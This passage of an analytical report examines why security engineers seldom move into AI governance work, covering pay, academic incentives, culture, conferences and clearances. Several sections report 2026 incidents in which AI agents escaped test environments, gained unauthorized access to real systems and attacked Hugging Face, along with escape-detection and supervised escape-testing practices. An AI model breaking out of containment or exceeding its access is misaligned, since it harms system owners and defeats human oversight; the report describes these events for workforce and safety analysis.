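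At OpenAI, the infrastructure job ranges from securing the firmware on individual machines to encrypting checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The engineer would defend against insiders and sophisticated outside attackers. The job pays up to $445,000 and lets the engineer build these defenses, whereas an engineer at RAND would write requirements for them.

Career advice for people worried about AI also favors AI companies. 80,000 Hours describes work against outside attackers as "especially conducive to working at frontier companies", although it also mentions government and think tanks. The Effective Altruism job board lists both a data center security job at OpenAI and a senior security post at the UK's AI Security Institute. A reader who wants to reduce AI risk could reasonably conclude from the two advertisements that either job would do so and that OpenAI's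 pays far more.

Engineers may also see high pay as a way to do good. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of shares. An engineer who stayed in a job paying $362,500 would earn $233,320 more a year before tax than in the nonprofit job at $129,180. Donating all of the difference would cover the salaries of nearly two analysts at the US median.

The weakness of this argument is that AI governance does not seem to be short of money, so the engineer's time could be worth much more to a think tank than the salary difference. But the engineer may never hear this, because the companies have no reason to mention it and a small think tank may have no recruiter.

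Governance organizations can still offer independence. A company engineer who doubts that a proposed safeguard will work usually can't publish that doubt or brief a legislator without permission. Some people who worry about AI also won't work for a frontier company at any salary, because they refuse to help build it. No one knows how many experienced security engineers feel this way.

Security startups compete for the same engineers. They can offer technical work, shares, and a chance to sell a tool that AI companies will use. 80,000 Hours encourages engineers to found these startups, especially ones that defend AI systems against foreign governments or control AI systems that may misbehave, because few existing security firms do either. It names Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures as possible sources of support for founders. Coefficient Giving also funds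 nonprofits, so it may be helping to create startups that compete with its own grantees for staff.

No posted salaries are available for these startups, and their shares are riskier than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A founder may well earn less than a government engineer for the first few years. Unlike a think tank job, though, a startup offers the possibility of a large gain later.

Successful governance work could even make the competition for security engineers worse. 80,000 Hours expects commercial demand to rise as new security policies take effect. If a rule requires AI companies to meet a higher security level, they must hire or buy the expertise to meet it, and the think tank that proposed the rule may lose its engineer to one of them. Everett Smith's move from RAND to a startup is consistent with this, but one case is weak evidence.

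### How the 2026 incidents changed demand

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access through a test environment that a third party had misconfigured. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. A company's security engineers now had to defend against its own models as well as thieves and spies.

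Anthropic says it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, a number that is easy to misread. It says it also rotated some researchers into safeguards and security and paused most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) presented the engineers' move as something the company was now doing in response to the incidents.

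The move of the 150 engineers began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed the July incidents, so the incidents did not cause it. Anthropic says it moved them because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using many more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure faster than it could secure it. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The move is therefore evidence that more capable models raise the demand for security work.

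The number also includes reliability and privacy work, and the 150 could all have been existing staff. But it is still larger than Chaver's estimate of about 120 contributors worldwide. A frontier AI company that suddenly needs more security work can move good software engineers off its products for a few months and have its security team direct them. A think tank with one security engineer or none can't do this and must recruit from outside.

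The incidents themselves did create work. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved its riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and built a program that detects an attempt to escape and blocks it before the action runs. It also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a list of practices:

- Run each test in a hardened environment without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation begins.
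- Have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close human supervision.
- State in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and stop the run if it goes out of bounds.

Each testing organization needs someone to do all this, and the first two items in particular require knowing how attackers get out of isolated systems. The work has probably grown at the AI Security Institute, which reported its own incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. The incidents have therefore likely raised demand at government institutes and nonprofit testers as well as at the companies, and all of them will be looking for similar engineers.

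It is harder to say how much demand rose. Anthropic reports that July's events made better defenses even more urgent than it had thought, and that it is "redoubling" its efforts, but it gives no hiring numbers. It first published *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) on August 20, three weeks after disclosing the incidents. But it had advertised security posts before the incidents too, including *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) on June 8 and the staff-level post in February. Measuring the rise would require comparing the number of open security posts at each company before and after July. The wider market was growing anyway, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 21 percent more information security analyst jobs in the US between 2025 and 2035, compared with 6 percent for computer occupations as a whole.

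CAISI's February notice cited a "severe shortage of candidates", and NIST used the same phrase in a notice for specialists in offensive cyber operations. But according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* (the center has since changed its name), none of the center's teams was hiring by September 30, including the two that work on agent security and cyberattacks, so even an engineer willing to accept a government salary had no job to apply for there.

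## What does the move do to a security career?

Joining an AI governance organization is riskiest for academics without tenure, because universities reward papers at a few security conferences rather than policy reports. For practitioners, the risk depends mostly on whether the new job still involves working on real systems. Conference organizers publish good figures on how hard it is to get a paper accepted, but the evidence on practitioners' careers is weaker and comes mainly from career advisers and interviews in a related field.

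### How academics earn standing

Computer security researchers publish mostly at conferences. The four most prestigious academic ones are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Universities look for papers at these conferences when making hiring and tenure decisions, and a record of such papers helps researchers win grants. CSRankings, a website, ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences, so a think tank report adds nothing to a department's score.

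*Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu et al., 2022) reports on interviews with 21 reviewers for these conferences, including 12 chairs. In *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, a 2025 talk that draws on the study, co-author Adam Doupé quotes a chair who wouldn't blame authors for gaming the system if their "job depends on getting these papers in".

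Official rankings also seem to affect where researchers submit their papers. Submissions to NDSS rose from 694 for 2024 to 1,311 for 2025. Christina Pöpper, who co-chaired the 2025 conference, writes on the NDSS website that she can only speculate about the reasons. But she notes that Chinese rankings had just moved NDSS into their top tier, which seems to have brought in many more papers from Chinese authors.

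NDSS, IEEE S&P and USENIX reject most submissions. The NDSS figures below come from *NDSS’25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025). The IEEE S&P figure comes from a volunteer's tally, zhangzhangup's *Computer Security Conference Acceptance Rate*, and the USENIX rate comes from a worked example by Doupé.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2025, summer round | 365 | 74 | 20.3% |
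| NDSS 2025, fall round | 946 | 137 | 14.5% |
| IEEE S&P 2024 | 1,449 | 258 | 17.8% |
| USENIX Security 2025 | 2,385 | – | About 17% |

The overall rate at NDSS was 16 percent. If every submission had that chance and the results were independent, a researcher would need four submissions for an even chance of at least one acceptance:

1 − 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50

Established research groups probably do better. Still, an academic needs a steady supply of projects, and a year spent on policy reports interrupts it. The gap may not show until a year or two later, when the academic has little to submit.

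The review calendar makes a gap slower to fill. According to USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), authors could submit to the 2026 conference in August 2025 or February 2026 and waited about 14 weeks for a decision. They couldn't resubmit a paper in the second round if reviewers had rejected it in the first. USENIX had also stopped letting reviewers ask for major revisions. At NDSS, 87.3 percent of the papers sent back for major revisions in 2025 were eventually accepted.

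### Why a policy report earns little

Soneji and colleagues asked reviewers in 21 interviews how they judge a paper. Novelty came up in 19 interviews, correctness in 9, the quality of the experiments in 7 and writing in 6. A think tank report often sorts known attacks for officials, which can be very useful without being novel.

Reviewers also want something they can inspect. USENIX requires authors to share their code and data when they submit, or explain why they can't. It rejects even accepted papers if authors withhold this material without a satisfactory reason. The Internet Defense Prize, which USENIX awards with money from Meta, goes to research with a working prototype. ACM CCS's *call for papers* is less strict and makes inspecting code and data optional.

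A proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement may have no code to share. Tee and Happel's program for identifying chips is closer to what security conferences publish, though a security reviewer would probably also want to see attempts to break it.

Reviewers are another problem for governance proposals, since many of them aim only to make cheating more expensive. SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, published a rebuttal of reviewers who treat security as all or nothing and see no point in a defense that has a weakness. The rebuttal argues that no system is secure and that reviewers should compare a defense with the best existing one. It doesn't establish how common such reviewers are. If they are common, a location check that stops ordinary smugglers but not a foreign intelligence service could get hostile reviews, even though a government might reasonably adopt it.

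The conferences are more open to policy than this suggests. USENIX lists "security and privacy law, policy, and/or ethics" among its topics, along with methods for detecting counterfeit hardware. The first paper in dblp's listing for the *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025* (2025) is a study of AI apps that generate fake nude images of people. That study is relevant to policy, though a study of existing apps is easier to ground in data than a design for a treaty that doesn't exist yet. AI security has also become the most popular topic among NDSS submissions, although its acceptance rate is not the highest.

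Some conferences also accept "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organize and evaluate existing research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy judges these on their value to the community, whether or not they contain new results. RAND's 2024 report, which sorts and rates ways to steal model weights, roughly fits this format. USENIX also accepts such papers but expects more than a survey, such as an analysis of gaps in existing approaches.

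An academic at a think tank could therefore write up the same research twice, once for officials and once for a conference. For USENIX, the conference version would have to be anonymous and no longer than 13 pages. USENIX allows preprints but forbids submissions of previously published work, so the author should check with the chairs before the think tank publishes its version. The think tank may not want to pay for this extra work.

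A tenured professor can skip the second version and keep the job. A doctoral student or an assistant professor takes a much larger risk, especially if the work becomes classified and can't be published at all.

### What practitioners keep and what lapses

Most security engineers in industry build a reputation by finding vulnerabilities, writing tools, giving talks and defending large systems, and they don't need conference papers. The table gives a rough judgment of what happens to each of these activities in a typical policy job.

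| What builds standing | After the move |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found and reported | Old ones stay on the record. Finding new ones becomes a hobby unless the job includes testing. |
| Tools that other engineers use | They need maintenance, and users may switch if the author has no time for it. |
| Talks at practitioner conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON | These can continue, though perhaps about policy instead of new attacks. |
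| Large systems defended | This stops on the last day of the old job. |

Infrastructure engineers probably lose the most from the move, because a think tank has no large data center to defend and they can't practice on one at home. An offensive specialist who joins a government testing institute still attacks systems every week, and a hardware specialist can buy a few chips and experiment on them.

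Infrastructure engineers often have little public record. Their best work may have been preventing an attack, and their employer may not let them talk about it. A report published under their name at a governance organization could make them more visible than ten years of good defensive work did.

Keeping skills current is harder because security work is changing so quickly. 80,000 Hours cites Mozilla data showing that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the previous year. A paper accepted for USENIX Security 2026 describes Bond, an automated system that confirmed 155 previously unknown vulnerabilities. An engineer who spent those months writing policy memos would have missed a large change in how people find bugs.

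It is unclear how much security engineers considering the move should worry about their skills going out of date. Engineers who stay in industry also have to relearn their jobs as parts of what they know lose value. Understanding how attackers think probably stays useful longer than knowing a particular tool. But an engineer at a think tank has fewer chances to learn new tools, and nobody nearby to notice if they fall behind.

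### Unclear roles and few senior colleagues

The most detailed evidence on what such jobs are like comes from public-interest technology, a broad label for technical work done for the public benefit, often at nonprofits. Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers interviewed 11 senior people in the field in 2021 for *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (2025), and discussed the results in 2023 with a group of 20 that included eight of the original 11. The participants worked mostly on privacy, digital rights and internet policy, often for advocacy groups, so the match with AI governance is imperfect.

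Several participants described a job that outsiders don't recognize, and one said "people have no clue that this role exists". A vague title such as "technologist" can also hide how broad the job is. Knodel and colleagues cite an earlier report's warning that nonprofits should not expect their only technologist to do everything from IT support to software development. A security engineer at a small think tank could easily end up looking after staff laptops, which would be hard to present later as senior experience.

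The Center for Democracy and Technology, the nonprofit where Knodel and colleagues did their study, had trouble defining such a role itself. In 2020 it set out to redesign the job of chief technology officer, which had developed without much planning over almost two decades. It then moved its technologists from a separate team into the teams that work on particular issues. This should give technologists more influence over policy, but they may see less of one another.

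Isolation can make it harder to learn. One interviewee, who runs a nonprofit and studies security and human rights, found it "incredibly difficult to learn and grow" without a network outside the organization. A mid-career engineer at a large company can show a design to someone who has built three similar systems, but at a think tank that engineer may be the most senior security person on staff after only eight years in the profession.

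80,000 Hours adds that newcomers may not be managed closely and will have to set their own direction. It also describes AI security as a small, closely connected field where organizations write papers together and sometimes share offices, and where word of good work spreads quickly. An engineer in London or the San Francisco Bay Area could probably find experienced people to talk to. Regular conversations with them would help but can't fully replace a colleague who knows the project.

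Being the only expert can also be an advantage. According to 80,000 Hours, leaders in AI safety sometimes don't realize that their ideas overlap with existing security work, so a new hire could save them months of reinventing it. An engineer who wants responsibility may get it sooner than at a large company, and may have junior staff to direct.

### Work that may go unused

80,000 Hours warns of "the chance that whatever you build won't get much use". Part of the reason is how long security projects take. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what another $10 million could achieve in two years. These included several kinds of applied security engineering, such as access control and protecting the keys that guard model weights.

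O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programs that run for several years. The survey is only a rough guide, since 53 of the 515 invited researchers took part and each rated only a few areas. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, though, an engineer on a two-year contract might do good work and leave before anyone could use it.

Some think tank work gets used in ways that an engineer could put on a résumé and a company would understand. Chaver writes that RAND's report on model weights became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. She also credits IAPS with first publicly promoting location verification for AI chips, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned and Nvidia developed as a feature. Chaver chose these examples to show the value of policy research, so they don't show how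 much influence the average report has.

### Why lawyers have an easier path

In his 2019 essay *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that technologists had no viable career path in public-interest work. He saw too few qualified people, too few organizations that understood they needed them, and too few places for the two to meet, and he considered the lack of demand from employers the biggest problem at the time. In a comment under the essay, a systems administrator near Washington asked what the prerequisites were and how to get involved.

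Schneier compared this with law. He writes that public-interest law did not exist as a field in the early 1960s and became one only after the Ford Foundation and others paid for university legal clinics and for fellowships at organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). By 2019, the ACLU could advertise for a staff attorney at one-third to one-tenth of normal pay and get hundreds of applicants. About 20 percent of Harvard Law School graduates went into public-interest law, while the share of computer science graduates who did similar work was "basically zero". According to *BlackHat 2019*, he told that year's Black Hat security conference that this was because "the path probably doesn't exist".

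These are Schneier's own round figures, but if they are even roughly right, people will accept a very large pay cut for work their profession respects. He says that major law firms expect their partners to have done some of this work. An equivalent in security would be a company that preferred to promote engineers who had spent a year advising a legislature.

A lawyer at the ACLU still argues cases and writes briefs, the same work law firms hire for, but a security engineer at a think tank may stop doing the work that companies hire for. Funding and respect alone might therefore do less for security than they did for law, unless the policy jobs include technical work.

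Some of what Schneier asked for now exists. The Public Interest Technology University Network started in 2019 and had more than 60 American member universities by 2024. There are also more courses, job boards and fellowships. Most of this helps students and people early in their careers. In 2023, people brought together by Knodel and colleagues still saw a major obstacle in the lack of incentives, rewards and accepted measures of success.

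Unlike in the situation Schneier described, the AI organizations that Chaver and 80,000 Hours write about already know they need security expertise. An engineer who contacts them today probably won't have to explain why a think tank should want a security engineer, though there may still be few open posts.

### Getting back into industry

A security engineer can take more risk if it is easy to go back. One of Knodel and colleagues' interviewees, a computer engineer who has also been a corporate policy executive, said that there was no pathway between nonprofits and companies. An engineer who returns after three years may have to persuade a recruiter that writing security requirements counts as experience. Because demand for security staff is growing, the engineer would probably still find work, but might be hired at a lower level or face a harder interview.

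A few careers show what is possible:

- Everett Smith went from RAND to a startup.
- One interviewee, a privacy engineer with 25 to 30 years in public-interest technology, has been a technology executive at a nonprofit and a leader in internet standards.
- Another, in France, combines security research with activism and a job as a nonprofit's technologist.
- Schneier teaches cybersecurity policy at Harvard and organized a day of talks on public-interest technology at the 2019 RSA Conference, a large industry event.

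None of these cases is typical. Schneier was already famous. Knodel and colleagues deliberately chose people who had succeeded, and acknowledge that they didn't speak to anyone who tried the field and left, or who wanted to enter and couldn't. Those people would know the most about how hard it is to return.

A leave of absence would let engineers try policy work without giving up their jobs. Schneier wants technology companies to offer sabbaticals for it and to value what people learn on them. He said in a talk, reported on the blog of the chip design software company Cadence, that a technologist with a year off would find it easier to go canoeing than to work in public policy.

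## Do security engineers and AI governance researchers see the same problem?

Better pay or a leave of absence will attract security engineers only if they see AI governance as security work. One explanation for the shortage is that many don't, because security engineers and governance researchers use different words, deal with different threats, hear about AI from different people and go to different events. Hacker culture's distrust of government and dislike of secrecy may also put engineers off.

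Much of the evidence for this explanation is testimony from people who work between the two fields, some of whom sell training or advice. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of security engineers whether they have considered a governance job and, if not, why. Recent surveys of security professionals about AI mostly cover tools and working conditions.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

| Meaning | Example of the work | Typical employer |
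|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI systems from attackers | Preventing a hidden instruction in an email from making an AI assistant leak files | Any organization that uses AI |
| Using AI for attack or defense | Running a model over source code to find bugs | Security companies, intelligence agencies |
| Keeping a company's models from foreign states | Guarding model weights | Frontier AI companies |

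Governance organizations usually mean the third, and extend it to chips and data centers. An engineer who searches for "AI security" jobs will probably find mostly the first kind, because far more organizations use AI than train it.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes people in technical and policy circles using "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably or inconsistently, and attributes this partly to the separate development of the two research communities. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the same problem and defines both terms. Its definition of AI security covers the traditional aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds accountability. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. Verifying an international agreement doesn't fit comfortably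 under either definition, because it involves checking a government's conduct. An engineer who learned the field from Cisco's framework might not recognize verification as a security job.

The two groups also look at harm in opposite directions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* explains that threat modeling aims to protect a system from its environment, while a safety assessment looks at the harm the system could do. Suppose a company gives an AI agent permission to delete files. A security engineer would first ask who could trick the agent or steal its credentials. A safety researcher would also ask what the agent might delete with no attacker involved. The paper warns that borrowing a field's terms without its rigor can give false assurance. This may be one reason security engineers are impatient with loosely worded AI proposals.

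Vocabulary alone is probably a small obstacle, because security engineers learn new terms all the time. It matters more before they apply, when a job title or an unfamiliar phrase can put them off reading the rest of an ad. An employer could test this cheaply by advertising the same job under two descriptions and comparing the applicants.

### Daily threats and catastrophic ones

Most security engineers spend their days on attacks that have little to do with advanced AI. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) cites research in which identity or privilege problems, such as stolen logins and excessive permissions, played a part in 75 percent of completed investigations. Attackers could begin spreading through a network in under 30 minutes. AI was speeding up these attacks, but attackers were still using routes defenders already knew. A hospital's security engineer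 therefore has good reason to think about ransomware before treaties on AI training.

Surveys of the profession cover this ordinary work. In May 2026, ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI, and its *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) is about AI's effect on their jobs, especially junior ones. The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders, and 92 percent were concerned about the effect of AI agents on security. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, which presents the results, treats this as a problem of access. It recommends giving each agent an identity, the fewest permissions it needs, and continuous monitoring. These measures are sensible and would also help against an agent that misbehaves on its own, but the 92 percent figure is almost no evidence of how many respondents fear a catastrophe.

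The closest thing to a survey on catastrophic risk comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report answers from 111 American national security practitioners, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026:

- The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent.
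- One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 percent or more.
- Asked for the top three AI threats to US national security, 72 percent included deliberate misuse by adversaries, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI.

These respondents don't seem to think loss of control is science fiction, but only 16 percent of them, about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and their recommendations, and 85 percent of those who answered already worked on AI risks or opportunities. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit behind a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A random sample of security engineers might answer very differently.

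The answers may also be out of date, because the survey closed before the news that AI agents had broken out of tests and into real systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

Security engineers may not be unusual in putting everyday harms first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of the AI researchers surveyed were *most* worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, yet AI safety organizations still recruit from that profession. A person can rank another danger first and still take existential risk from AI seriously, as many of the national security respondents evidently did. So different daily priorities probably reduce the number of engineers who look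 for governance work, but they don't show that engineers would reject the work if someone described it to them.

### Tired of AI marketing

Security engineers have heard many promises about AI from vendors. *Black Hat State of Security Vendors* (Schneier, 2026) relays Andy Ellis's review of the vendors at that year's conference. A little over half of the booths mentioned AI or agents in their taglines, and in several product areas almost every vendor led with AI. Ellis found plenty of tools that show customers how bad their security is, and wished for more that improve it.

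Some of the promises have already failed. Vendors were enthusiastic about the "autonomous security operations center", where AI would do much of the work of watching for attacks, but a year later SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from Black Hat that AI was still not replacing professional expertise. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* complains that AI and newly funded marketing budgets crowded out familiar risks, such as those to critical infrastructure and mobile devices.

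Practitioners' own experience gives them grounds for doubt. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50 to 78 percent in a year. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that 63 percent of practitioners described significant shortcomings in how AI detected and responded to threats, up from 45 percent in 2025. Some of the rise in reported shortcomings may come from more people using the tools and seeing them fail.

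Governance organizations could have trouble recruiting security engineers if their warnings sound like a sales pitch. An engineer who has just sat through a presentation about revolutionary AI may not be receptive to a think tank's claim that AI will soon transform the world.

Security engineers who doubt an AI product may still think AI is dangerous. A model that misses intrusions is a poor defensive tool but might still help an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the security company CybaVerse surveyed 141 security professionals at a London trade show. Most thought systems like Mythos would increase cyber risk more than they reduced it, according to Greenberg, in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk*. The survey is weak evidence of their views on loss of control, because it was about cyberattacks and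 CybaVerse, which sells security services, benefits when customers are worried. Still, it doesn't suggest that the profession dismisses advanced AI as hype.

Skeptical engineers may be the ones governance organizations need. One respondent to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and another complained that AI companies' models "fail drastically" in national security settings. An engineer who has spent ten years testing vendors' claims would be good at telling hype from reality. A think tank might therefore recruit better if it asked engineers to check claims about AI rather than accept a particular one.

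### Different events and media

Security engineers can miss AI governance job openings because the two groups look in different places. Open Philanthropy's staff used the EA Forum to explain their failed search for a security expert in 2019, but most senior security engineers probably don't read that forum. EA Tech London's event page for a meetup, *Cybersecurity for AI Safety*, introduces the hosts as "effective altruists in tech" and lists 38 people as going. By comparison, S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) gives a reported attendance of more than 23,000 for Black Hat and says DEF CON has grown to the same size.

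Security engineers hear about AI at their own conferences, but usually in a different form than governance researchers do. In August 2026, DEF CON's AI Village offered hacking competitions, live deepfake demonstrations and a contest involving Pokémon. An attendee could spend the weekend there learning about AI without finding out that think tanks hire security engineers.

Harriet Farlow founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to raise awareness of AI security. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she recalls telling people to care about "something they've never heard of before" when the only evidence was classified. About two and a half years later, businesses were paying attention. Her profile at the Future of Life Institute shows that she also has ties to people who worry about existential risk from AI. Her account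 is one person's experience, and her customers were businesses buying a service, whose reasons may differ from those of engineers choosing a job.

The explanation is plausible and easy to check. Governance organizations could ask every applicant where they saw the advertisement, then post the next one on security mailing lists and at a few regional conferences. If many more qualified engineers applied, the old advertising channels were part of the problem. How much employers also favor people they already know is a separate question about hiring practice.

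### Disclosure and secrecy

Security engineers generally expect flaws to become public. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) describes the security community's decades of resistance to the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the manufacturer, gives it a limited time to fix the problem, and then publishes.

jefftk (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, contrasts this with biosecurity as effective altruists practice it. Good computer security culture encourages people to break new systems, publish tools that find flaws automatically, and ignore anyone who tells them they don't need to know something. In the effective altruist part of biosecurity, people discourage the search for vulnerabilities and keep quiet about dangerous ones, which they call "information hazards". He expects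 a newcomer from computer security to find this "very strange, and potentially rotten".

He still defends the caution because the two fields differ in what happens after someone discloses a flaw. A software company can issue a fix, programmers can avoid repeating the mistake, and users often have cheap ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor to notify, a specific fix can take years, and protecting everyone in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

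Security experts have brought their own norms to biology before. In 2012, scientists and officials were debating whether to suppress research on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Two security experts knew the dangers of publication but doubted that secrecy would hold. *Steve Bellovin's "Lessons from Suppressing Research"* (2012), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes Bellovin, a computer security researcher, as thinking it "far from clear that suppression is the right answer". In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier drew on the history of cryptography to argue that neither deleting technical details nor national export controls would work.

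Only some of the flaws that concern AI governance researchers can be fixed before they are published. If a researcher finds a bug in a server that stores model weights, the owner can patch it, so the normal practice of publishing a flaw after it is fixed works. But if the researcher finds a way to make an AI model with public weights give useful instructions for a biological weapon, no company can recall every copy. A chip manufacturer may be able to fix a flaw in a chip's location check with an update, but if the flaw is in the hardware, publishing it could help smugglers for as long as the existing chips stay in use.

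The two groups disagree less about secrecy than the slogans suggest, since security professionals also keep secrets. Hacking but Legal's *The Industry That Fights Governments for a Living Won't Fight This One*, an essay by a practitioner with about two decades in the field, describes colleagues who often withhold vulnerabilities until a patch exists and share intelligence only through trusted channels. Such people might still object to secrecy with no end date, or to rules they must follow without knowing the reasons. An organization could address much of this by explaining at the interview what it withholds, who decides, and when it reconsiders.

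### Government and effective altruism

Distrust of authority has a long history in hacker culture. Hacking but Legal traces it to people who saw encryption as a defense against government surveillance, an attitude that the encryption disputes of the 1990s reinforced. DEF CON jokes about this distrust with "dunk-a-Fed" pool parties, where government officials get soaked (Fortune, 2024).

Some AI governance proposals would give governments new ways to monitor computing, so an engineer from this tradition might object to the aim as well as the method. But Hacking but Legal describes anarchists, market libertarians and progressives who share little except a skepticism of centralized power, and some of them should be equally suspicious of power held by a few large AI companies. An engineer with that worry could be drawn to a rule that limits those companies.

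Plenty of security engineers have also worked for or with governments. According to Hacking but Legal, the security community generally had a positive view of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, whose leaders had spent years building relationships with its members. That goodwill suffered in 2025, when the Trump administration ordered an investigation of CISA's founding director, Chris Krebs, and suspended the security clearances of everyone at his employer, SentinelOne. More than 730 people signed an open letter in protest. When Reuters asked 33 large security companies for comment, 32 declined or didn't reply. In January 2026, CISA, the FBI and the NSA withdrew from the RSAC Conference, one of the main places where engineers meet officials, after its organizer hired another former CISA director.

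The essay is openly political and is about the industry's silence rather than its career choices. It suggests that some engineers now have a specific reason to avoid US government work, distinct from a general dislike of government. That reason should matter less for a university center in Britain than for CAISI, and less for a nonprofit that criticizes official policy than for one that depends on official access.

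The evidence on effective altruism is even weaker. jefftk predicts how a security engineer would react to effective altruist biosecurity, but he is describing one habit of one part of the movement. He also says he picked up his security knowledge as a software engineer. No poll of security professionals' views on effective altruism seems to exist. Some engineers may avoid an organization because of its donors, and others may never have heard of the movement, but nothing published shows which group is larger.

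### Where the two groups already meet

The most direct attempt to connect the two groups is the AI Security Forum, a series of one-day events that began in 2023 as the "X-infosec Forum". The organizers, who include Jeffrey Ladish and Caleb Parikh, hold it in Las Vegas just before DEF CON, when many security engineers are already in town. They are motivated by catastrophic risk, and wrote in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24*, an invitation posted on the EA Forum, that securing transformative AI was "on the critical path to preventing a global catastrophe".

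The 2025 AI Security Forum, an event for about 200 people, covered both groups' concerns. Participants could build hacking agents in one workshop and discuss how to verify AI agreements in another. Mauricio Baker of RAND set aside time in his session on verification to cover concrete ways to get involved. A separate AI Security Forum in Washington drew about 150 people that year, including staff from AI companies and several US government departments, and took place again in June 2026.

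Two of the Las Vegas talks show what the groups share and where they differ. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, treated AI agents as possible insider threats that might conspire against their developers. Security engineers know insider threats well, since a trusted employee with a valid password is one of the hardest attackers to stop. Shlegeris argued that the AI version has "fundamental structural differences" from today's main security problems and needs new solutions. Joshua Saxe, then Meta's AI security lead, considered the security of AI agents "not fundamentally different" from earlier challenges such as malware, which the industry reduced to an acceptable level through many partial measures. They were discussing somewhat different risks, but their disagreement is technical, and a security engineer could join it without first accepting a particular philosophy.

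The incidents of summer 2026 made the overlap between the two fields easier to see. AI agents from OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI staff presented the case at Black Hat that August. In *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*, Fowler (2026) called OpenAI's warning there "stark" and more surprising than the rest of the talk about AI. When an AI agent escapes a test environment and then breaks into a company's systems, that is a loss of control that security engineers can investigate with familiar methods. Security leaders and academics also met that summer at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which said they had recently watched AI systems operate "in ways previously unimagined".

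But interest was rising before Mythos. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the model, a San Francisco conference on AI security called [un]prompted was oversubscribed, with more than 700 people in the room and 1,500 online, according to wkandek (2026). One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, had used the company's Claude Code tool to find 22 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, where he had never found one before. In April, Schneier and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence gave keynotes at a SANS Institute summit for practitioners. In June, academics and practitioners met at the Stanford Security Lab's *The Real World AI Security conference 2026*, the first in a planned annual series.

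More interest in AI security does not necessarily lead to more applicants for governance jobs. Of the 26 speakers listed for the 2025 forum in Las Vegas, 17 worked for companies, two for RAND and two for the UK's AI Security Institute. An engineer looking for a job there would have met many more potential employers from industry than from governance.

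## When do clearances and nationality rules get in the way?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. An engineer without a clearance can't take an AI governance job that requires one, and an engineer who has one may lose it by moving to an AI governance organization that does no classified work.

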